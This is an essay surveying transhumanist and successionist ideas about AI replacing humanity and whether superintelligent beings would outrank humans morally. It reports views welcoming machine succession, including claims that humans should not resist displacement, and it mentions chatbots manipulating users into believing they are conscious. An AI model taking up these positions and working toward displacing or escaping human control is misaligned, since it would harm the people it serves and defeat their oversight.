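# Human Obsolescence and What Superintelligent Successors Would Owe to Humans

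## What is human obsolescence, and what could become of humans?

Human obsolescence is the prospect that machines, or people greatly altered by technology, will surpass present humans so far that human work is no longer needed, human decisions are no longer followed, or human lives no longer have the importance they have now. The idea is older than the electronic computer. Much writing on it comes from transhumanism, the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. If transhumanist hopes come true, some people will probably still remain biological and slow, by choice or because they lack the means to change, and it is unclear what the more capable beings around them would owe them.

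### The vocabulary

Max More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, repeats his 1990 definition of transhumanists as people who seek to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form, through science and technology. In a question-and-answer guide for the World Transhumanist Association, Nick Bostrom (2003) defines transhumanism as the movement that thinks it possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally, above all by ending ageing and enhancing people's minds and bodies. A future in which intelligent machines flourish and humans have died out might fit More's definition, since intelligent life would have gone on evolving, but it would be hard to fit to Bostrom's, which requires improving the human condition. Bostrom also describes a world that respects people's choice to remain unenhanced.

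A posthuman is a being that is descended from humans or made by them, and that has capacities far exceeding those of any present human. Bostrom allows for several kinds, including artificial intelligences built from scratch, biological humans after many profound augmentations, and enhanced uploads. An upload is a digital mind (one that runs on computer hardware) made by copying the structure of a particular human brain. Posthumans and ordinary humans could exist at the same time, and Bostrom warns against taking the "post" to mean that humans must have gone.

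A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Bostrom distinguishes a weak form, which is a human-like mind running faster, from a strong form that is also qualitatively smarter. He imagines an upload running at a thousand times the speed of a brain. To such a mind, a human who took one minute to answer a question would seem to take nearly seventeen hours. But Bostrom points out that running a dog's brain faster would never produce a human intellect. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) roughly defines the strong form as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

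Last, a successor is a posthuman or machine that replaces humanity as the most capable kind of being, whether or not humans survive.

### Three things "obsolete" can mean

Predictions that AI will make humans obsolete may be about work. Economic obsolescence would mean that machines do everything useful at least as well and as cheaply as humans, so nobody needs human labour. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described an extreme form of this in *The Universal Robot*. He expected machines that could replace people in every essential task, from manual work to research and running companies. Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end, though he thinks automating the rest of life threatens human well-being and meaning.

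Human obsolescence can also be political, meaning that humans are no longer in control, either because they have formally handed over authority or because the real decisions happen too fast and at too high a level for them to follow.

Obsolescence may also be moral, meaning that humans would matter less. If a human's interests conflicted with those of some greater being, the human's interests would rightly count for less than an equal's would. This differs from the worry that human lives would become empty, because a miserable person counts as much as a happy one. Danaher (2020) addresses the worry about empty lives in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*. He distinguishes at least four forms of obsolescence, asks whether human life could still have value under them, and concludes that the usual fears are less compelling than they first appear.

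Neither economic nor political obsolescence implies moral obsolescence. Suppose an eighty-year-old bookkeeper has retired, and her old firm now uses software to do its accounts. An illness has left her unable to move or speak, so her daughter, who holds a power of attorney, decides where she lives and how to spend her money. Nobody needs her work, and she no longer runs her own affairs. It doesn't follow that a hospital may test a dangerous drug on her, or that her pain counts for half as much as her daughter's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, no serious philosopher argues that people who cannot see, hear or use their legs have lower moral status than anyone else.

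Philosophers disagree about people with the most radical cognitive disabilities, who may lack self-consciousness or the ability to govern their actions by reasoning. The dispute is over whether such mental capacities are what makes a being count fully, or whether being human is enough. Nobody in that debate appeals to whether the person has a job or holds power. An argument that humans would matter less than their successors therefore also has to start from something other than jobs or power, most obviously the difference between the minds.

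(The bookkeeper's case only blocks an inference. She has a daughter, and she has courts run by people who will themselves grow old. Humans who had lost both work and control to machines might count for exactly as much as before and find nobody willing to act on it.)

### Moral standing and moral status

"Mattering" can refer to moral standing or to moral status, a distinction that Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* takes from the philosopher Allen Buchanan. A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right. On most views, a dog has moral standing because kicking it is wrong for the dog's sake, not only its owner's, while a stone has none. Moral status is how much, or in what way, a being counts compared with others that have standing. Most people who grant that dogs count still place them below persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds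 of Moral Status* treats the two terms as synonyms, but the question of successors is hard to state without Buchanan's distinction.

Full moral status is the highest status that ordinary morality recognises. It brings a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even for the sake of several others. Some philosophers add a strong reason to help it and treat it fairly. Beings with full status have it equally. On the usual account, a being has full status if its capacities reach a certain threshold, so a person who reasons brilliantly gets no more protection than one who reasons passably. Philosophers disagree about whether there could be a second, higher threshold that humans cannot reach.

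The difference matters because standing alone would give humans little protection. A superintelligence could agree that humans count in their own right and still treat them roughly as humans treat sheep, with some concern about cruelty but little hesitation about using them. To be safe on moral grounds, humans would also need to keep their status.

Losing out to another being doesn't show that a being has lower moral status. Suppose a rescuer can save either a person or a rabbit, but not both, and saves the person. Some philosophers hold that death is much worse for the person, who loses far more by it. That difference would justify the choice even if the two had equal status. Likewise, a successor with more at stake than any human could have a stronger claim to resources without having higher status. Utilitarians, who judge acts only by how much good or harm they do, would decide all such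 cases by what each being stands to gain or lose, and might see little use for ranking beings by status.

### Four outcomes

What the successors would owe depends on what has become of the humans. Chalmers identifies four options for people in a world with machines more intelligent than any of them: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Humans could go extinct without a war. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a New Atlantis essay hostile to the idea, quotes Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who looked forward to it. They expected humans to find their niche on Earth "crowded out by a better and more competitive organism". Machines might take up the land and energy that people live on, as an incoming species takes over a habitat, until no people are left.

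Chalmers describes isolation as little or no contact between humans and machines. In Moravec's version, machines work well in space, so industry moves out to the richer resources of the solar system and the Earth becomes a nature preserve, which the machines subsidise. Humans keep the planet while the machines spread through the rest of the universe. Chalmers also mentions an arrangement in which humans, machines or both live in their own virtual worlds.

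Samuel Butler described humans becoming inferior to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Man would live on under the machine's rule, probably better fed and cared for than in his "present wild state", but would have no say in the arrangement.

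Integration means that humans become superintelligent themselves. In one version that Chalmers describes, tiny devices enter a person's brain and each attaches to a neuron. The device learns to simulate that neuron's behaviour, replaces it once the simulation is good enough, and moves on to another. Eventually every neuron has been replaced by an emulation, perhaps running on a computer outside the skull. Engineers can then speed up and extend the emulation. Chalmers thinks people who want to match the machines will probably have to give up their biological core entirely in the long run.

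Chalmers prefers integration, which he reaches by ruling out the alternatives. Extinction is plainly undesirable from a self-interested standpoint. Many would see isolation as ignoring progress elsewhere. Inferiority could rob human lives of significance, and it may not be workable, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people. Butler's comparison to a horse and its rider hides this problem, because those two live at about the same speed. Chalmers grants that inferiority would be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above all else, but would still much rather be their peer.

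That ranking may help a person decide what to hope for, but it does little to settle what anyone would owe to whom. It also treats the four outcomes as if all of humanity had to share one of them. A mixture seems more likely. Some people would integrate, while others, unwilling or unable to, would live as inferiors or in isolation, partly among beings who used to be their neighbours. Questions about duties to the weak are most pressing in that mixed world. Extinction and integration also raise the questions of whether it matters that humans as such continue, and whether the enhanced being that results from integration is still the person who began it.

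Bostrom was fairly unworried about a world where enhanced and unenhanced people live together. He argued that societies already protect people of very unequal abilities, and that a continuum of differently enhanced people would be more likely than two hostile camps. The tallest nine-tenths of the population could in principle enslave the shortest tenth, but they don't. This is a good reply to the fear that any difference in power leads to slaughter, but a weaker one when the gap is very large, because tall people depend on short people and gain little by ganging up on them. Bostrom treated a being able to take over the planet alone as a separate case. He held that whoever created it would first have to make sure it was humanely inclined.

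### From Butler to Vinge

Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, had Darwin's theory in mind. Machines had advanced from the lever to the great steamships far faster than any animal or plant had developed, and people were giving them more power to regulate themselves every day. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he concluded. He imagined that humans would lose control but have as much work as ever, and he expected machines to treat them kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all reproduce them. He then conceded that machines might eventually manage their own reproduction, which would remove most of the reason to expect kindness. Butler ended the letter by calling for people to destroy every machine immediately.

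In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described how machines could overtake humans. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before that proviso. If the machine is that docile, humans give up inventing but stay in charge, which is the reverse of Butler's picture. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, and that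 one would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial offspring had displaced it. Moravec saw these machines as heirs and did not consider this a loss. In *The Universal Robot*, he predicted that robots would have roughly the competence of reptiles in the first decade of the twenty-first century and would reason somewhat like humans by the 2030s, and that machines able to replace people altogether would come after 2050.

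In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between person and machine, and biological improvement of the brain. He based his forecast mainly on the steady growth of computer hardware, but acknowledged that superhuman intelligence might never arrive if single neurons do much more computing than most people believed. He doubted that laws could stop its development, since any country that held back would expect a rival to go ahead.

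Vinge also described a best case, in which humans would become their own successors and the unaltered "stay-behinds" would be treated benignly, perhaps with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Even if they appeared to be masters, these people would have lost both work and control, and their comfort would depend on the goodwill of others. The only reason Vinge could offer for expecting such goodwill was a half-remembered rule of Good's about treating one's inferiors as one would want to be treated by one's superiors.

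The date Good predicted for his machine passed without it being built. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades. The period Vinge predicted ends in four years. As of December 2026, AI does not yet surpass the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, but it has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

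## Do transhumanists want humanity to be succeeded, and by what?

Moravec, Vinge and Good all expected machines to overtake humans but disagreed about whether to welcome it, as transhumanists still do. Almost by definition, transhumanists want the most capable beings of the future to far exceed present humans, so in that limited sense they all want humanity to have successors. They disagree about who the successors should be. Some want machines to take over, many want to become the successors themselves, and others hope that humans and new kinds of minds will live side by side. A fourth position, that AI should remain a tool of humans, appeals mostly to people outside the movement.

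AI successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. It belongs to the first position, though several of its best-known proponents hold views that fit partly under the first and partly under the second.

### Machines as heirs

Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, argues for welcoming machine successors by comparing them to children. He imagines intelligent machines that grow out of humans, learn their skills and share their goals and values, and calls them "children of our minds". Parents generally want their children to outdo them, so on this view humans should want the same of these machines. The argument depends heavily on the shared goals and values, because a machine without them would be humanity's child only in the sense that humans had caused it to exist, which is true of everything humans make.

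Five years earlier, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) had described a long interval before the handover in which humans would stay in charge. They would live on pensions funded by taxes on robot-run companies, as governments gradually lowered the pension age towards birth, and would vote mainly to protect those pensions. He thought people should have few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build a robot that enjoyed the role. In effect, he was describing AI as a tool for much of the twenty-first century. When machines eventually matched human reasoning, humanity would have either produced "a worthy successor" or turned itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

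Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, liked Moravec's metaphor of "mind-children" but was mostly thinking of people who rebuild themselves as machines. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) complained that bodies wear out and brains learn slowly. He cited experiments in which nobody could take in and retain more than about two bits of information per second for long. At that rate, someone who studied twelve hours a day for a century would learn about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky concluded that people would eventually replace every part of the body and brain, and so become machines. When he considered whether machines would then have replaced us, he answered that it makes little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them". That is a good answer if each machine is a rebuilt person, but a poor one if engineers build the machine from scratch,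 since then nobody has become it. Minsky used "mind-children" without separating the two cases.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thinks succession will happen whatever people prefer. He gave a four-step argument in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view that could settle how to run the world.
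2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

He said these steps together make succession to AI or to augmented humans inevitable. The first step looks weaker than the others, because countries don't need to agree about everything to hold back one technology. Even if the whole argument works, it shows only that succession is coming.

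Sutton has separate reasons for being glad about succession. He sees four stages of the universe: dust, stars, living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work, and now beings that other beings design. He recommends embracing this latest step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk. He told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as something alien and horrifying. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't settle the matter, since Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton went on to say that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view, because if nobody can stop succession, people who object to it can't decline it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a harsher version,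 in which Sutton grants that machines may "displace us from existence" but says we should not resist.

Sutton also rejects Moravec's interim arrangement. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical.

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement (e/acc) in 2022, appeals to thermodynamics. In notes that the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Verdon says that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. One aim of e/acc is to help this process along, and Verdon has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that anyone should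 help, just as it doesn't follow that doctors should breed antibiotic-resistant bacteria because natural selection favours them.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has a more selective view. He wants a "worthy successor", which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes as an AI so far beyond the human that people would actually want it to replace them. He sets two criteria:

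- **Consciousness.** The successor must have experiences of its own. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame that may be the most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to a torch that carries it but may not be the best carrier.
- **Autopoiesis.** The word means "self-creation". The successor must keep remaking itself, gaining new powers and discovering kinds of experience and value that no human could imagine.

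These criteria exclude a great deal. A superintelligence that felt nothing would fail the first however clever it was, and one that spent eternity on a single fixed goal would fail the second. Wright (2026), in *AI After Us*, discussed with Faggella which succession scenarios to avoid, so he plainly doesn't favour whatever machine happens to win. But there is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious, which makes the first criterion very hard to apply before handing over the world. And neither criterion mentions how the successor treats humans. An AI could meet both and let everyone starve. (The philosopher Derek Shiller has a different argument for replacement, based on how well the new beings' lives would go.)

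### Becoming the successor

Most transhumanists would rather become posthuman than be replaced by something else. Max More wants people to direct their own evolution beyond the human form. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge gradually with their technology, and he thinks the resulting civilisation will still be human even when little of it is biological. Bostrom has argued that becoming posthuman could be very good for a person, who might gain a much longer healthy life, a better mind and richer emotions. All three views start from things people already want for themselves, so people can find them attractive without taking an impartial view of what is best for the universe.

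Not all transhumanists want to become software. The philosopher David Pearce expects "biohackers" to rewrite their own genes, changing their senses, moods and motivation, until biological humans have edited themselves into posthumans. His main motive is to end suffering. According to the show notes for *A Negative Utilitarian Vision for AGI* (Faggella, 2026), he believes humanity's overriding duty is to phase out the biology of suffering throughout the living world.

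*The discipline and the normative deficit* (2024) distinguishes the first two positions by what persists. Transhumanists hold that humans will become posthuman as apes became human, with the same being passing through different stages. On the rival view, which the book calls posthumanism, something different supersedes the human. The distinction doesn't depend on how strange the end result is. A person who had edited herself for a thousand years might resemble a present-day human no more than a machine built from scratch would, but she would still have had a childhood.

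### Living side by side, or keeping AI as a tool

In Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds*, the biologist Michael Levin treats humans and today's AIs as two points on a wide spectrum of intelligent beings. He proposes "synthbiosis", a search for mutually beneficial relationships between radically different beings that evolve together at different rates, with none succeeding another. Bostrom is among those who want to become posthuman, but he belongs here too because he wants a world in which people may also stay as they are. He was the first guest in Faggella's interview series on worthy successors, in an episode titled *AGI That Saves Room for Us*.

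Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, gives a subtler version of this idea in Faggella's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*. He sees the successor as a wiser civilisation, and AI as a set of tools that could help people think more clearly about what is good. On this view, humanity's successor is a greatly improved humanity.

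Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, objects to the idea that a more valuable species could have a claim to take humanity's place. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. But she doesn't want to stop the species from changing. Humans have always changed, and the shift to an agricultural diet even reshaped their jaws. She thinks Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* defends fixed human traits, and that this is not enough. She wants a humanism that helps people decide which changes to accept.

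The tool view is easiest to defend if AI systems have no moral standing. If they came to have it, the view's supporters would need to answer Sutton's complaint about slavery, and Moravec's suggestion that engineers could build contented servants is not obviously reassuring. A person could also want AI as a tool for becoming posthuman.

People who want the same future may still disagree about how to reach it. In an interview on the *London Futurists* podcast, hosted by Wood and Chace, Faggella discussed a three-by-three grid that plots the future people want against the methods they favour. Someone could want machines to succeed humanity but insist on a century of preparation first. Verdon, by contrast, wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible.

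### What technologists have said since 2015

Arguments like these have moved from books into the AI industry. According to Vox, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk in 2015 of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of one's own species. Page thought digital minds should take over, and Musk disagreed. The public knows about the quarrel through retellings rather than anything Page has published, so the details may be unreliable.

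Ten years later Faggella was bringing together people who took roughly Page's side. In June 2025 he held a symposium, "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind", in a San Francisco mansion (Torres, 2025, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*). A second, invitation-only symposium followed in September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel attended it on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She found people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help to shape US policy on AI. When Carson made his remark about tools, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

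Even there, the guests wanted different things. A biologist looked forward to merging humans with AI and said that only a select group would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company was content for humans not to survive at all, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. This is good evidence that succession has supporters inside the leading laboratories, but weak evidence of how many, because Faggella chose the guests.

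Also in June 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated at length and said that the question had many others implicit in it. When Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes. As Torres notes, Thiel went on to say that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, and that he would rather keep his body than have a computer program simulate him. That puts him among the people who want to become posthuman. Someone with that ambition has reason to hesitate if "the human race" means people as they are now, so the pause doesn't necessarily show a wish for extinction.

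Musk's position is less clear. On 5 October 2026 he posted on X that propagating superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that runs first when a computer starts and loads the operating system, which then takes over. Musk made the same comparison in 2014, but he hoped then that humans were *not* just a bootloader for digital superintelligence.

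*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects several reactions to Elon Musk. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk, the world's richest man, was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his endgame. Dean Ball, of OpenAI, took Musk to be claiming that people are building a successor species, and asked others whether they believed it.

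Musk might have meant only that humans will lose their importance, not their lives. A bootloader stays on the computer after it has done its job, with nothing more to do. He might even have had a merger in mind, since he has said that he founded his brain-implant company Neuralink to help humanity merge with AI, though a bootloader doesn't merge with anything. One sentence on social media isn't enough to tell which he meant, but human survival isn't part of what the post describes as success.

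### Does becoming posthuman also end the species?

Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of transhumanism, thinks the contrast between the first two positions hides what they have in common. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) describes a two-step agenda: first create or become a posthuman species, then replace humanity with it. AI successionists want to build the new species from scratch, while most others want it to be an extension of themselves. Torres counts both as "pro-extinctionist". In theory, someone can accept the first step and reject the second. Torres calls this the "coexistence view", as opposed to the "replacement view", but considers coexistence totally implausible.

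If every human became posthuman, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, no matter who had wanted it or how gently it happened. Transhumanists reply that voluntary change is not replacement. Some earlier human species also disappeared by evolving into later ones, without any generation having to die in a catastrophe. *Why I am not a successionist* compares humans evolving into something better to the evolution that led from chimps to humans. It compares AI succession to chimps raising llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. A biologist might record the end of a species in both cases, but only in the second are the chimps replaced by something other than their own descendants.

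I think the reply succeeds if two conditions hold.

Each person who changes has to survive the change, and each has to be free to refuse it. Torres disputes that uploading meets the first condition, arguing that a program can be copied and a self can't. This objection hardly applies to the biological changes that Thiel and Pearce want. The second condition is more troublesome. Torres reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks merging with machines is the only way people can survive the arrival of superintelligence. If that were true, refusing would mean death, and few people would call that choice voluntary.

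Torres also predicts that the people who refuse would "obviously" die out. In a world run by posthumans, they would do nothing useful and would use up resources that posthumans could put to other purposes, so Torres asks why anyone would keep them around. That's a fair question, and transhumanists who promise coexistence should answer it. But the argument doesn't show that humans would die out, because Torres assumes that posthumans would keep others alive only if they were useful. People routinely look after relatives who are no use to them and pay to protect animals they will never see. They have also wiped out many species unintentionally by taking the land. Whether posthumans would protect humans or displace them depends on what they would owe to humans and whether they would act on it.

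The label "pro-extinctionist" is also too broad. It covers both people who would welcome the end of humanity and people whose plans, in Torres's opinion, would bring it about. Supporting a plan doesn't mean wanting its harmful results, although supporters should have to answer for them. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* similarly questions whether people learn anything from the acronym "TESCREAL", which Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined for transhumanism and several related movements. Torres is nevertheless right that a person could reject AI successionism entirely and still support a future in which unaltered humans don't last.

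### Why successionism spreads

Kulveit explains why successionism appeals to people and deliberately ignores whether it is true. People who build AI usually know the argument that minds much more powerful than ours might not stay under our control, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit adds other sources of tension: the sadness of becoming obsolete, the dread of a catastrophe, the wish to be on the winning side of history, and a long experience of technology making life better. These thoughts and feelings are hard to reconcile, and people are drawn to ideas that relieve the tension. Successionism relieves nearly all of it at once, because if AI is humanity's rightful heir, then the people building it are heroes on the winning side of history and the future will be good.

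On this account, the ideology can form without anyone inventing it, because people recombine existing ideas and the most soothing combinations spread furthest. Kulveit lists among these ideas contempt for humans as "dumb apes", the extension of moral concern to new groups, Moravec's description of machines as humanity's children, and claims that succession is inevitable. He adds that AI systems may now spread such ideas themselves, for example when a chatbot persuades its users that it is conscious and deserves their help.

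The account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no surveys or experiments to test it. One reader objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the ideas of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Defenders of humanity also have a motive for their view, since most humans want to go on mattering.

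Where a belief came from can still be relevant. Parents who say their child's school is the best in town would probably say so even if it weren't, so their word is weak evidence. But that doesn't mean the school is bad, and someone would have to look at the school to find out. Similarly, if Kulveit is right about why many AI researchers accept succession, their acceptance gives other people little reason to accept it. It also gives them no reason to think that Sutton's or Faggella's arguments fail. Kulveit believes that successionist ideologies are false and dangerous, and he puts his counterarguments in a separate appendix.

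## Would superintelligent beings have a higher moral status than humans?

Faggella's phrase "worthy successor" suggests that a mind could be so much greater than any human's that it would deserve humanity's place. Samuel answers that humans are valuable to themselves. Even if they are, this doesn't settle how much their interests should weigh against those of a greater mind. Philosophers have discussed this as a question about moral status. A post-person (also called a "supra-person") would have a higher moral status than a person. A mere person, such as an ordinary human adult, meets the conditions for personhood but not for any higher status.

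Most philosophers in this debate were thinking of biologically enhanced humans. But their arguments depend on what a mind can do, so they mostly apply to a superintelligent machine as well, provided it has moral standing.

### Personhood as a threshold

In 2009 Allen Buchanan argued that enhancement might raise a being's status as far as personhood, but probably no further. He used Kant's idea of a person as someone who can act on reasons, hold others to account and answer to them in turn. A sheep with a human-level mind would qualify. But Buchanan accepted the usual view that personhood is a threshold, so enormously improving a person's practical reasoning would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

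Buchanan thinks this threshold matters because crossing it changes how others must treat a being. They must reason with it instead of manipulating it, they may coerce it only under certain conditions, and they may hold it responsible for what it does. He finds it hard to see how responding to reasons *better* could bring another change as important.

The philosopher David DeGrazia tried to describe beings who would have a higher moral status than humans. In his story, set in 2145, genetically modified people typically learn ten to twelve languages and remember their early childhood clearly. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they judge as well under stress as at leisure. They so rarely act against their better judgement that they regard anyone who does as having a psychological disorder. DeGrazia argues that these people could reason about humans as humans reason about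 dogs. A well-trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it to come when called and not to bite family friends, but humans rank it below persons because it is so much less accountable than they are. The people of 2145 might likewise find humans, who deceive themselves and break their resolutions, too unreliable to count as equals.

Buchanan replied with a dilemma. If every increase in accountability raises a being's status, there are indefinitely many ranks, including ranks among humans. If there is instead a second threshold, DeGrazia needs to say where it is. In his answer to his commentators, *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), DeGrazia acknowledges that Buchanan remained doubtful.

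Buchanan seems to be right on this point. The people of 2145 are better than humans in many ways, but the story doesn't explain why being more reliable should make it harder to justify sacrificing someone, and among humans it doesn't.

### Agar's three obstacles

Nicholas Agar, then at Victoria University of Wellington, agrees with DeGrazia that post-persons are possible. In 2012 he identified three obstacles to believing in them and tried to remove each one.

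If personhood is a threshold and everyone above it is equal, it seems that no being could have a higher status. Agar answers with a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Above a *strong* threshold, no improvement changes status. Above a *weak* threshold, moderate improvements don't change it, but larger ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school with introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish classes. Some intermediate students barely qualified for their class and others just missed the advanced one, but they all get the same lessons. If the whole human range is like the intermediate class, all human persons are equal and post-persons could still rank above them. This shows only that human equality is compatible with post-persons, and gives no reason to think that a higher status exists.

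The second obstacle is that persons are supposed to be inviolable already, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the benefit of others, and it is hard to see how any being could have a higher status than that. Agar relies here on Jeff McMahan, who thinks that hardly anyone believes in strict inviolability. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) says that most people would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could stop the murder of a very large number of others. He also thinks they are right to reject absolute prohibitions. An absolute ban on torture would forbid the mildest act that counts as torture, even to prevent a catastrophe, but might allow a very slightly milder act that doesn't count, although the victim would hardly notice the difference. McMahan concludes that people are all violable, but only to a very low degree. If so, another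 being could be violable to an even lower degree.

The third obstacle, which Agar considers the most serious, is that nobody seems able to say what would qualify a being for a status above personhood. Someone who could read the whole *Oxford English Dictionary* in minutes, for example, would just seem very clever. Agar replies that humans should expect to be unable to answer this question. If a form of reasoning is what makes someone a post-person, anyone who really understood it could do it, at least haltingly, and would therefore be a post-person too. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which a person doesn't really understand unless she can work through the main steps of the proof. A being just below the threshold might notice that others kept passing suffering on to it, but not grasp their justification for doing so.

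McMahan is more willing to guess. He suspects that Buchanan is right that merely having more of the existing human capacities wouldn't raise anyone's status. But self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged from improvements to simpler animal capacities, and further improvements might produce something new again. He gives two examples:

- Many people have thought that humans rank above animals because they have free will of a strong kind, which the laws of nature don't determine. Suppose the idea makes sense but humans don't actually have such freedom. Post-persons might.
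- Many philosophers connect moral status with moral agency, and moral agency with empathy. Post-persons might do better than empathise. They might directly experience another individual's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view.

The first example is more persuasive because it takes something people already use to rank themselves above animals and supposes that only post-persons have it. If either example works, Agar is wrong that humans could not describe a higher status, though he could still be right that there is one. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, thinks a capacity relevant to moral status might be as far beyond human understanding as cryptocurrency is beyond a sea turtle's. He adds that people who think status has several sources will find this possibility hardest to dismiss, since they have no clear reason to believe that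 humans have all of them.

### How many humans for one post-person?

McMahan supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone may kill one innocent person only when there is no other way to save about a thousand others from murder. On a strong threshold, the same figure applies when the people in danger are superhumanly intelligent, because they too are persons. McMahan suggests that if there were a second threshold, saving 950 or 900 of them might justify killing one human, while it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 humans to justify killing one of them.

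In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Shelly Kagan argues that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and that beings with more of those features should count for more unless something special prevents it. He developed this view for animals, and it ranks people above dogs and dogs above fish. It also implies that "superior beings" could outrank people, a possibility he finds humbling but acceptable.

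Kagan doesn't say how much superior beings would count, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose a human has a status of 1 and a post-person has a status of 2. On the graded view, a mildly enhanced person has a status of 1.1. Suppose also that the number of lives in McMahan's example, a thousand, falls in proportion as the status of the people in danger rises, and that everyone has the same amount to lose.

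| | Strong threshold | Weak threshold | Graded view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly enhanced people one must save to justify killing one human | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 909 |
| Post-persons (or, on a strong threshold, equally capable persons) one must save to justify killing one human | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Humans whose rescue matters as much as the rescue of one such being | 1 | 2 | 2 |

None of the three views permits killing one human to save one post-person. The post-person would have to count a thousand times as much as the human to justify that killing. A much smaller difference in status can justify leaving a human to die. If a lifeboat can reach only one of two rocks, a lone post-person with a status of 2 takes priority over a lone human and ties with two humans.

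The weak threshold and the graded view differ over people who are only slightly enhanced. The graded view also seems to rank ordinary humans against one another, because their capacities differ too. Kagan thinks these differences are so small that people can justifiably ignore them. For anyone who finds that inadequate, he offers a "limited hierarchy". He argues that moral rules have to suit the agents who use them, and humans can't reliably sort beings into dozens of ranks, so the best rules for humans would have perhaps half a dozen levels, with all normal human adults on the same one. This is an awkward basis for human equality in a world run by superintelligences, because they could probably manage many more ranks, and Kagan accepts that better judges might have rules with more levels.

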